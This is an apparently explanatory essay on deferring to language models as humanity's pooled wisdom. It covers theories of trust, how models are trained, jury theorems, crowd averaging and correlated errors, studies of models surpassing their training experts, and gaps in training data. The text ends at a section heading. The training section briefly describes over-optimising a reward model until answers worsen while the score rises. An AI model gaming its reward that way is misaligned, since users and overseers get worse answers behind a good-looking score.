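# Trusting AI as the collective wisdom of humanity: when deference is justified and what could still be wrong with it

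## What does it mean to defer to AI as the collective wisdom of humanity?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. Developers build these models by adjusting their internal settings until they predict human writing well. Because that writing comes from an enormous number of people, some commentators describe the models as the collective wisdom of humanity, which easily suggests that people ought to defer to them. To defer to a source is to believe or do something because the source gave it as the answer, rather than because you judged the matter yourself. People have long deferred to doctors, scientists and encyclopedias. Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things through others, including when they are right to defer.

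A doctor prescribes felodipine, a drug for high blood pressure, to a man who has eaten half a grapefruit every morning for years. His daughter asks a chatbot whether he can keep eating grapefruit. It answers that he should stop, because grapefruit slows the breakdown of the drug in the gut and so lets more of it into the blood. The answer is correct, and she takes grapefruit off the shopping list, but she knows no pharmacology, and a false explanation of the same length and tone would have looked just as good to her.

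### Using, relying, trusting and deferring

The woman defers to the chatbot when she believes, because of its answer, that grapefruit is bad for her father. She would have been using it as a tool if she had asked it to arrange his medicines in a table, which she could have checked herself. If she had treated the answer about grapefruit as a reason to ring the pharmacist, she would have been relying on the chatbot to flag possible problems and leaving the verdict to someone else.

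Whether she also trusts the chatbot depends on what trust is, and philosophers disagree about that. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argues that trusting someone means relying on their good will, which mere reliance doesn't require. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because his habits had nothing to do with them. As a first approximation, Baier defines trusting someone as accepting that they could harm you out of ill will or indifference, but not expecting them to. People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them, as when they have to keep buying food from the local shop after someone has poisoned goods on its shelves.

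Philosophers who follow Baier tend to conclude that we can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. On the usual view, a chatbot has no good or ill will towards the woman, so she can depend on it only as Kant's neighbours depended on him. Some add that what looks like trust in a machine is really trust in the people who built it. Many also distinguish trust from reliance by the possibility of betrayal, and it sounds absurd to say that a chatbot betrayed someone. But *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier made the weaker claim that those who trust can be betrayed "or at least let down". It is less obviously absurd to say that a chatbot let someone down.

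C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), describes a second form of trust, which requires no good will in the thing trusted. We trust something in this sense when we rely on it and stop thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground but tests it before each step, whereas on a pavement they walk without thinking about the ground at all. A climber can trust a rope in this way, and trust in an old rope depends more on its history of use than on its manufacturer's intentions. Nguyen also observes that the people who build machine-learning systems often do not understand their inner workings, which makes it hard to treat all trust in such systems as trust in their makers. He means this account to supplement the older ones, not replace them.

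In a New Statesman essay (2021), Nguyen gives the example of a shopping list that he and his spouse share online. In the shop he buys what is on it, often without remembering which of them added what. This kind of trust is efficient because it lets people act on outside information without checking it, and it is dangerous for the same reason. Donati (2025) looks for a middle position, rejecting both the outright dismissal of trust in autonomous systems and the use of frameworks designed for "genuine" trust.

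The dispute matters less for deference than one might expect. A thermometer has no good will, but it is still sensible to believe its reading when someone has a fever. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the character and values the company intends for its chatbot Claude, warns against unhealthy dependence on AI but compares the acceptable kind to reliance on a good doctor, an encyclopedia or a domain expert. These examples fall on both sides of Baier's distinction, since a doctor can have good will and an encyclopedia cannot. Good will adds some assurance about situations that nobody foresaw. For example, a pharmacist who cares about her customers will ask what else the father is taking. Anyone who defers to a machine needs to get that assurance some other way.

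### How developers make a language model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect a vast body of text, including web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and computer code, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. Given "The capital of Australia is", it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text continues with "Canberra", which we'll treat as a single token. If the model gave it probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is about 0.22 when *p* is 0.8 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's billions of settings in the direction that reduces this error, and repeats this across the whole body of text.

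That measure of error depends only on how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. If most people who wrote about Australia believed that Sydney was the capital, the model would score best by predicting "Sydney". In practice, accurate prediction still requires a lot of accurate information, because so much of what people write is true or depends on things that are true.

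A model fresh from pretraining continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with more questions, as on a printed exam. Developers change this in post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, then ask people to pick the better answer from pairs it has produced. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores any answer by how much raters would probably like it. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is only a proxy for quality, so if developers optimize for it too strongly, the answers can get worse while the score keeps rising.

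Some developers replace part of the raters' work with written principles. In an early account of its method, Anthropic described a first phase in which the model learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to a set of principles, followed by reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. In January 2026, the company published a new version of the principles for Claude (Fortune, 2026). Amanda Askell wrote most of it, with contributions from colleagues and several Claude models. This stage therefore brings in the judgement of a small, identifiable group.

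Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known results or code that must pass a set of tests. The model generates many attempts, the program marks each one, and training makes the patterns behind the successful attempts more likely. Nobody needs to have written a successful solution beforehand, so the model can learn methods that were not in its training text. This training offers much less direct help with a question like whether to forgive a brother, because a program can't check the answer.

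### The argument for deference

In popular writing the link between collective wisdom and deference is usually a mood more than an argument. One commentator on the website treehole.hk, uneasy at how wise AI seemed, decided that its wisdom was only what humanity had woven together over its long history, and cited some three hundred billion words of human writing behind ChatGPT. Spelled out, the case for deference has three premises:

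1. A large language model pools what humanity has written.
2. Pooled judgement is better than individual judgement.
3. One should defer to the better judge.

Therefore one should defer to the model.

Premise 1 is partly right. Anthropic describes Claude as having emerged primarily "from a vast wealth of human experience", and a sociologist writing in The Conversation in 2023, with a much more sceptical purpose, stressed that language models depend completely on human knowledge and labour. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (2026) calls this phenomenon "collective empiricism". For example, a model that has never worked as a programmer can produce working code because so many programmers have left traces of their experience in text. But the paper denies that this amounts to a unified human understanding, or that the output comes from a group that has its own position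 and is responsible for what the model produces.

This caveat matters for premise 2. The familiar evidence for the wisdom of crowds comes from cases where many people judge the same question and someone combines their judgements by a rule, such as taking the average. Even then, as Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, how wise a crowd is is an empirical matter that depends on who is in it, how their judgements are elicited and how they are combined. A language model pools human writing in the loose sense that it was trained on a great deal of it, but it may not pool human *judgements* in the sense that premise 2 needs. If it doesn't, the argument uses "pool" in two different senses.

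The third premise leaves out a comparison. The chatbot is a better judge of drug interactions than the woman is, but the pharmacist may be better still, so it does not follow that she should defer to the chatbot. The premise should instead be that she should defer to the best judge she can reasonably reach, and which judge is best depends on the subject. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority, which is relative to a person, a domain, a time and a goal, such as gaining true beliefs. By this definition, a chatbot could be an authority for the woman on the chemistry of grapefruit but not on whether her father would rather change his pills than his breakfast. A further question is whether deference should go so far that an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons, or whether the verdict should be weighed along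 with them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave premise 3 its strong form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His principle of epistemic deference holds that such a system's beliefs are probably more likely than ours to be true on most topics, and that we should therefore defer to its opinion whenever feasible. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* classes the principle as a heuristic. Bostrom introduced it while discussing how to choose the values of a superintelligent machine. He worried that people may be badly wrong about what is good, and thought they would do well to hand over some of the work of finding out.

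The principle gives the argument about chatbots only limited support, for two reasons. First, a superintelligence is superior by definition, but someone has to show that an existing model is superior in each subject. Lange asks for sustained accuracy in the domain, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice when they should not believe the system. He thinks few current systems easily meet these conditions, though some medical-imaging systems come close. Second, even for a superintelligence, the principle assumes that the system's stated opinions match its beliefs, which is true only if the system is honest. Bostrom himself warned against assuming that a superintelligence would share human values.

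One can also accept the conclusion without the first two premises. Chess players defer to engines that learned entirely by playing against themselves, without any human writing, because the engines win. A strong enough record on some class of questions could justify deferring to a language model in the same way, even if "collective wisdom" described the model poorly. Rejecting deference altogether therefore requires more than showing that the description is wrong.

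### Three senses of "its answers are good"

Defenders of deference often reply to an objection by asking the objector to suppose that the model's answers are good. This can mean three things:

- The model is right more often than any rival source the person could consult.
- The model is right in the case at hand.
- The user knows that the model's answer is right.

An answer can be good in one of these senses but not another. The most reliable source available will sometimes be wrong, and even a poor source can give the right answer. An answer that is good in the last sense must be right, since nobody can know something false, but it need not come from the most reliable source. If the woman knew that the answer was right because she had worked through the pharmacology, she would have no need to defer. For someone who defers, the knowledge has to come from evidence about the source, such as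 its record on questions like hers.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reliabilist justification, which a belief has when it comes from a process that usually yields truths, from reflective justification, which requires a person to have examined the grounds for the belief. If a model is right more often than its rivals, a user can have reliabilist justification for believing its answers without having examined the grounds for them.

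Even people who are hopeful about AI advice worry that we may not be able to tell when it is right. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber argues that trusted AI advisers could help humanity coordinate against catastrophic risks. He assumes the advisers will give good answers, but one of his reasons for doubt is that those answers might be too hard to validate. Anthropic concedes a similar problem with values: it might succeed in making Claude trustworthy and still impose restrictions that it would regret if it could better verify that trustworthiness.

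Collins (2024) complained in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that ChatGPT produced fabrications as fluently as facts. Whether this objection succeeds depends on which sense is meant. Suppose the woman's brother raises it against what she did about the grapefruit. If she knows that the answer is right, the objection fails, because she has some way to tell this answer from a fabrication. If the answer merely happens to be right, the objection holds, because she would have believed an invented interaction just as readily, even though her father is safe. Now suppose, with made-up figures, that the chatbot is right on 97 out of 100 such questions and the pharmacist on 94. Then fabrication is no reason to prefer the pharmacist, who makes twice as many mistakes. It is still a reason to ask both when the stakes are high, since nothing on the screen shows which three answers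 are wrong.

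## When is a pooled answer better than the people it came from?

The second premise of the argument for deference was that pooled judgement is better than individual judgement. This is true of some crowds but badly false of others, and the mathematics of voting and averaging explains most of the difference. Mathematicians developed it for juries and committees, but much of it also applies to a program that learns from many people's writing.

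### Majority votes

Suppose the woman in the grapefruit example had asked 101 people, instead of a chatbot, whether her father could keep eating grapefruit, and had gone with the majority. If each person has a 60% chance of being right, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is, the chance that at least 51 of them are right is about 98%. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority has about a 2% chance, which is much worse than any one person's.

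The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the general result in 1785. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives, his theorem has three assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct whatever the voters think.
- Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is greater than 1/2.
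- The voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

It follows that the probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows (keeping the number odd, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

Adding two voters to a group shows why. They can change the verdict only when it was decided by one vote. In those cases, the original verdict is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the new voters correct it if both are right, which gives (1 − *p*)*p*², or 0.144 when *p* is 0.6. They overturn a correct verdict if both are wrong, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)², or 0.096. Each extra pair therefore makes the group more accurate when *p* is above 1/2 and less accurate when it is below.

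Real voters are not equally competent, so a majority vote can be less accurate than an expert voting alone. If a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time votes with two friends who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, and she would do better to ignore them. It would take about 40 independent people at 60% to match her. The best rule gives each vote a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's probability of being right. The pharmacist's vote then has a weight of about 2.2 and each friend's about 0.4, so she outvotes them both. Using this rule requires knowing how competent each voter is.

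### Averages

Many questions ask for a quantity rather than a yes or no. In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, 787 of which were usable. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, gave the median guess (the middle one when all are put in order) as 1,207 pounds and the true weight as 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and corrected the median to 1,208 and the true weight to 1,197. The mean guess was exactly right, at 1,197 pounds.

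An identity due to Scott E. Page describes what happens when we take a mean:

(error of the mean)² = average of the individual (errors)² − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between the individual guesses and their mean. Suppose three people guess that a jar holds 6, 12 and 15 sweets, and it holds 12. Their squared errors are 36, 0 and 9, which average 15. The mean guess is 11, and the guesses lie 5, 1 and 4 away from it, so diversity is (25 + 1 + 16)/3 = 14. The squared error of the mean is therefore 15 − 14 = 1, which is correct because 11 is one away from 12. At Plymouth the mean had no error, so diversity equalled the average squared error. Wallis cites a standard deviation of 61.9 pounds, so a typical guess was off by about 62 pounds, but the errors cancelled completely in the mean.

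Since diversity cannot be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. But the crowd can still do worse than its best member, as it did when one of the three people guessed the number of sweets exactly. In the weight-guessing competition, the winner guessed 1,197 pounds. The mean was only as accurate as his guess, and the median was 11 pounds further off.

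*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) adds that a median is bound to beat about half the individual guesses, because every guess on the other side of the median from the truth is further off. Beating half the crowd is therefore no sign of wisdom, and the paper proposes the winner of a forecasting contest as a more natural standard. It also criticizes much of the evidence for wise crowds as anecdotes like Galton's. But nobody at the show could have known beforehand whose card to trust, and pooling has the practical advantage of not requiring that knowledge, which a comparison with the winner leaves out.

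Now suppose the jar holds 20 sweets and the guesses stay the same. The average squared error rises to 95 and diversity is still 14. The mean is 9 sweets too low, so its squared error is 81. Averaging removed the disagreement among the three guessers, but it couldn't correct the error they shared, which was guessing too low. According to *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), the first explanation that comes to mind for successes like Galton's is that people's errors spread evenly around the true value and so cancel. Whether errors spread that way depends on the people and the question, not on the averaging.

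The choice of pooling rule matters too. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that a few absurd guesses would not have moved Galton's median. One extra card with a guess of a million pounds would have raised the mean from 1,197 to about 2,460. They also show that pooling can make a group contradict itself when it answers several linked questions. Suppose three experts consider whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain level by 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice if they do, and whether it will be free of ice. One expert says yes to all three, another says yes only to the claim about greenhouse gases, and the third says yes only to the conditional claim. Each expert is consistent, but the majority holds that the gases will pass the level, that the ice will go if they do, and that the ice won't go. Medians and means have the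 same problem with linked quantities, such as employment, productivity and GDP. A pooled answer can therefore be good on its own and still be inconsistent with the pooled answers to related questions.

### Errors that people share

We can put a number on the damage that shared errors do. Think of each source's error as the sum of a part that all the sources have in common and a part of its own. The error correlation *r* is the fraction of the variance (the average squared size of the errors) that comes from the common part. Averaging *n* sources divides the variance of the separate parts by *n* and leaves the common part untouched. If every source's error has variance σ², the variance of the average is therefore σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* fully independent sources it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

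*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 1,000 sources and a correlation of 0.1, *m* is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. It is still about 10 with a million sources, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*. Lowering the correlation to 0.01 raises *m* for the original 1,000 sources to about 91. A large crowd therefore gains far more from lowering the correlation between its members than from adding members. The formula assumes that all sources are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, so it is only a rough guide for real crowds.

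Majority votes have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader. Suppose that everyone, including the leader, would be right 60% of the time alone, and that each voter copies the leader with probability 0.2. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. That is below one half, so in a very large crowd the majority is wrong whenever the leader is. Copying therefore lowers the crowd's accuracy from nearly 100% to 60%, even though four out of five voters still judge for themselves. With voters this accurate, the same thing happens at any copying probability above one in six.

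People's errors can be correlated even if they don't copy each other. A secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another, but the voters may still have read the same newspapers, learned the same methods or heard the same lying witness. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that the independence assumption in Condorcet's jury theorem requires the truth itself to be the latest common cause of all the votes, with nothing shared in between. Jurors all see the same evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

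Once we take the shared evidence into account, we can plausibly treat the votes as independent, as the theorem requires. But then we can no longer assume that people are right more than half the time, because some evidence misleads most of those who see it. The Encyclopedia calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. It favors a theorem with a more modest assumption, roughly that easy questions are more common than equally misleading ones. Larger groups still do better under this assumption, but only up to a ceiling. For example, suppose that each person has a 70% chance of being right on nine questions in ten, and a 30% chance on the tenth, where the shared evidence is misleading. An individual is then right 66% of the time. A huge crowd is right on almost all of the easy questions and almost none of the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 90%, and adding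 more people cannot raise it above that.

### Finding a correct minority

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method that can sometimes find the right answer when most of a crowd is wrong but a minority knows better. Suppose 65% of a crowd say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 35% correctly say that it is not (the capital is Harrisburg). The organiser also asks everyone to predict how the others will answer, and on average they predict 75% for yes and 25% for no. "No" is 10 points more popular than the crowd predicted, so the method picks it as the "surprisingly popular" answer.

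The method works because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that many others don't, so they answer "no" themselves but predict a lot of "yes" answers. Those who believe the capital is Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement, so they also predict a lot of "yes" answers. Almost everyone therefore expects more "yes" answers than there are. The method made about 21% fewer errors than simple majority voting.

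The method assumes that people who think they have inside knowledge really do have it. If 10% of a crowd believed that the Moon landings were fake and people predicted, on average, that 6% would, "fake" would be surprisingly popular too. The method also requires information beyond the answers themselves, just as the weighted vote requires knowing who the pharmacist is. Ordinary writing rarely includes predictions of what other people think, although "contrary to popular belief" comes close to one.

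### How training on text can do the work of a vote

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out a formal connection between pooled answers and language models, even though a language model does not collect votes. The paper uses "transcendence" for cases in which a model trained only to imitate a set of experts performs better than the best of them.

Their analysis begins with a case in which the model cannot beat the best expert. Suppose several experts answer the same questions, each is equally likely to have supplied any given training example, and the model learns to predict the examples perfectly. The probability it gives to an answer is then the average of the experts' probabilities of giving that answer. If the model chooses its answers with those probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score.

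But developers can use a setting called temperature to change how closely a program follows the probabilities it has learned. At a temperature of 1, the program chooses answers with exactly those probabilities, and as the temperature approaches zero, it picks the most probable answer almost every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that choosing answers at a low temperature amounts to a vote among the experts. If the most probable answers score better on average than the best expert, any low enough temperature produces transcendence.

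In a chess position with one winning move and six bad ones, each player in the training data might find the winning move 40% of the time and play each bad move 10% of the time. A model that copies these players will also find the winning move 40% of the time. One common way to apply a temperature *T* is to raise each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this raises the winning move's probability to about 73%, and near zero it raises it to practically 100%. But if the players choose a single tempting blunder the other 60% of the time, the model near zero temperature will blunder practically every time. The players are like the earlier crowd of 40% voters, except that 40% is enough to win when the wrong votes are scattered over many options.

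Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, using about a billion games from the website Lichess written out as lists of moves. They trained separate models on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned only by predicting the next character of these records, without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against three strength levels of the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

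Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. In games by the 1000 model, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the expectation that weak players play reasonably for a while and then make a serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a critical position can still be a good one.

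The researchers attribute the failure of the 1500 model to its less diverse data. They measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves in common positions, and found the most variety in games by players rated up to 1000 and the least in games by players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. Stronger players may more often make the same mistakes as each other, which a vote cannot correct. This is plausible, but the evidence is three data sets and a measure that leaves out most of the middle of the game. Both of the successful models stopped at around 1500, so another possibility is that models of this size, trained in this way, cannot play much better than that on any human games.

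Zhang and colleagues also tested several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models scored better at lower temperatures. This suggests that the effect is not limited to chess, though it doesn't show that any of the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text. The researchers write that their result shows a model removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

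### Beyond the vote

Voting is only one way for a group to outdo its members. A hospital sends each question to whoever knows the subject, and sometimes it has two specialists work out together what neither could alone. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, argue that a model can do something similar with its training data. They distinguish skill denoising, which is the voting effect, from skill selection, which is like sending a question to the right specialist, and skill generalisation, which is like specialists combining what they know.

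To test these separately, they needed to know exactly who knew what. They took a large network of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names with invented ones, so that no model could already have been trained on these facts. They created simulated experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about others, and generated short paragraphs from what each expert believed. They trained a small language model on these paragraphs and measured how many of the true facts it could complete.

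In the test of denoising, each expert got a random selection of facts right and the rest wrong. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The right name could come out ahead even though each expert was usually wrong, because their mistakes were spread over many different names. Condorcet's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only questions with two answers.

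Selection matters because a vote fails when non-experts share a misconception, as they often do. Selection works only if people write more about what they know than about what they don't. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each scores 50% on an even mix of questions. If both write equally about everything, a model that copies them also scores 50%. If the expert on each subject writes 90% of the text about it, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. It beats both experts without a low temperature. The proof that a copy can't beat the best expert doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply each example.

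In the experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the experts kept to the areas they knew. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to their own areas. But the experiment included only fairly disciplined experts. Even at the loosest setting, an expert was five times as likely to write down a fact from an area they knew completely as one from an area they knew nothing about. On some subjects the least informed people write the most, and the experiment did not test that case.

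Generalisation covers questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another might know where that author was born, but nobody knows both facts. The researchers trained a larger model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 combined facts that each fell within one expert's area. The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34% of the questions that combined two experts' knowledge. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, got 20%. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%. It scored over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step, here the author's name, because this splits the question into two easier ones that individual experts could answer.

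These experiments show that a model can outperform all of its sources by imitating them, and they identify conditions under which it does. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled setting is limited. In the denoising experiment, for instance, the researchers programmed the experts to make mistakes independently, whereas people who write on the internet read and copy each other.

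## Is a language model really the pooled wisdom of humanity?

In the experiments with simulated experts, the researchers controlled what each expert knew and how much each one wrote. No one had that control over what humanity wrote down, and developers make many selections and adjustments between that writing and a model's answer. The argument for deference starts from the premise that a language model pools what humanity has written, and that premise can fail at any of these stages.

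### What people wrote down

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is one of the largest sources of training text. *Holes in the web*, an Aeon essay by a Cornell researcher, compares each language's share of the archive with its number of speakers. English is spoken by about 20% of the world's people and makes up 44% of the archive, while Hindi is spoken by about 7.5% and makes up 0.2%. Per speaker, the archive holds about 80 times as much English as Hindi. Tamil has more than 86 million speakers and makes up 0.04%.

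This imbalance hardly matters for the grapefruit question, because felodipine works the same way in Tamil Nadu as in Toronto, and a model can learn a fact from English text and state it in Hindi. It matters more when only one community knows something. The essay cites a study of medicinal plants in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea, which found that more than 75% of 12,495 plant uses were unique to one local language.

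Some knowledge was never written down in any language. In Bengaluru, the Neeruganti community managed a chain of linked lakes for centuries, sharing out the water and advising farmers which crops would suit the season's rain. People restoring the lakes now ask the community's elders for advice because nobody recorded the methods. An architect trying to revive traditional Indian building techniques missed his chance to learn how to make one kind of limestone brick when the last artisan who knew how died. Common Crawl also covers only 18 years of web pages. It includes earlier writers only if somebody has put their work online, and most people who have ever lived left no writing.

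A belief can be missing from the pool and still be false. The Aeon author's father avoided surgery for a tumour on his tongue, secretly took a traditional herbal remedy, and recovered, though his son still finds it hard to believe that the herbs did it. But if thousands of patients took such a remedy and hardly any left a record, no method of averaging what people wrote can show how many got better.

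### What experts tell each other

Even scientists, who publish constantly, leave a lot out of their papers. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that new scientific knowledge forms mostly in conversation, within small groups of experts who know each other, and reaches print late. Collins, a sociologist, spent 45 years among physicists who look for gravitational waves. He once sent some of them a paper by a physics professor that attacked the accepted design of their detectors. One called it professionally done, but the physicists chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, he had little record of achievement, the journal's authors mostly cited each other, and the paper looked like the work of people who reject relativity.

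Collins and Thorne think judgements like these are almost entirely tacit. Physicists absorb them by talking to other physicists and could not turn them into rules. Practical skills can also start out tacit. Some early builders of a high-voltage gas laser worked from circuit diagrams and failed because they put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which made its connecting wire too long. Before the explanation appeared in print, people who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser, and their lasers could work even if they didn't know why.

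Collins and Thorne altered a famous puzzle to show how models respond to something nobody has discussed. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which holds a car and the others goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping doubles the chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models that Collins and Thorne tested advised swapping. All ten people whose answers they counted said a goat might now be worth more than a car.

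This is a small test, and a model might reasonably treat the apocalypse as irrelevant detail, as a student in an exam might. Collins and Thorne expect models to start mentioning the goats once people have discussed the paper online, and would attribute the change to new human writing. That makes their claim hard to refute with any published puzzle.

Their argument is strongest at the frontier of a science. Pharmacologists settled the research behind the grapefruit warning long ago, and whatever they said to each other about it is now in textbooks. Some of the physicists' reasons, such as an author's record and who cites whom, also appear in print. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody could say how much self-citation is too much, and that a statistical filter would dismiss every radical idea along with the cranks. But the physicists dismissed this paper too, and one of them admitted the risk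 of missing an unknown Einstein.

Developers may also be able to train models on recorded speech. Collins and Thorne accept this but doubt that it would be enough, because a physicist hears the right conversations in the right order, after an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. But the woman with the grapefruit has never sat in on pharmacologists' conversations either. The knowledge that experts share only with each other is a reason for her to trust an expert over the chatbot, but not to trust her own judgement over it.

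### How a model combines what it has read

Nobody fully understands how a model gets from its training text to an answer. On one plausible account, which some AI researchers favour, a quick answer is something like a weighted vote. Passages count for more if they resemble the question or look like the sources behind accurate answers in post-training. Suppose 70 wellness pages praise grapefruit for people with high blood pressure, and 30 medical pages warn that it interferes with felodipine. If each medical page counts five times as much as a wellness page, the warning wins by 150 to 70. Such an answer draws on many writers and can be better than what most of them would have said, but it will still be wrong if nearly everyone who wrote about the subject was wrong.

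The account is simplified, because models can also answer questions nobody has answered before, such as the product of two long numbers. They do this better when they write out intermediate steps, as the model trained on simulated experts did. By working through the considerations, a model can do more than count who held which view.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, suggested thinking of a question to an AI as "asking the average data labeler", one of the people who write and rate example answers for developers (quoted in Willison, 2024). He was reacting to a proposal to ask an AI how to run the government. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, he gives the example of a request for the top ten sights in Amsterdam, which a model answers by imitating how labellers answered such questions.

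This is a good description of how a model learns the form of an answer, and perhaps of how it chooses ten sights. It is a less accurate description of how the model learns facts. Few labellers could explain how grapefruit slows the breakdown of felodipine, but the model can because it learned from pharmacologists' writing before any labeller saw its answers.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models with institutions instead of people. A market price compresses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, which is useful even though it leaves out most of the detail. The paper treats a language model as the same kind of lossy summary, but one that can also rearrange what it summarises. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, along with the people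 who rated the model's answers. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether the model is wise. People can plan around a price without supposing that the market believes anything, but they need to know what the price leaves out, such as the harm from untaxed carbon emissions.

Contradictory sources are hard to summarize. The neuroscientist Brette, in *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, argues that a statistical model of contradictory text doesn't resolve the contradictions, and will confidently assert one thing or its opposite depending on the prompt. Giving more weight to careful sources partly answers this objection. It can deal with the claim that the Earth is flat, because careful sources agree that it isn't, but it helps much less when careful sources disagree, as Brette says they do in every working science.

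The user may not find out that there was any disagreement. A search engine returns several documents to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer, as *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) points out. The Aeon essay imagines training text in which 60% of mentions of a favourite food are of pizza, 30% of pasta and 10% of biriyani. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that had learned those proportions exactly would answer pizza 78% of the time and biriyani 2%. Lowering the temperature suppresses blunders in chess, but it also suppresses minority tastes such as a preference for biriyani, which are not mistakes.

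### Why no way of pooling is neutral

Suppose three judges must decide whether a singer owes a theatre damages. She owes damages if she had a valid contract not to sing elsewhere and she sang elsewhere.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did she sing elsewhere? | Does she owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

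She pays if the judges vote on the first two questions and draw the conclusion from the results, but not if they vote directly on whether she owes damages. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The climate experts in the last section could leave their group with inconsistent majority views, but a court has to rule one way or the other. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule avoids the problem if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all judges alike, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

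Something similar could happen in a language model that learned from lawyers divided like these judges. A quick answer would tend to follow what most of them said about damages. If the model worked step by step and took the majority view at each step, it would reach the opposite verdict. Asking a model to reason before it answers may therefore change how it pools the opinions it learned from, as well as how carefully it applies them.

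### The voting rule inside human feedback

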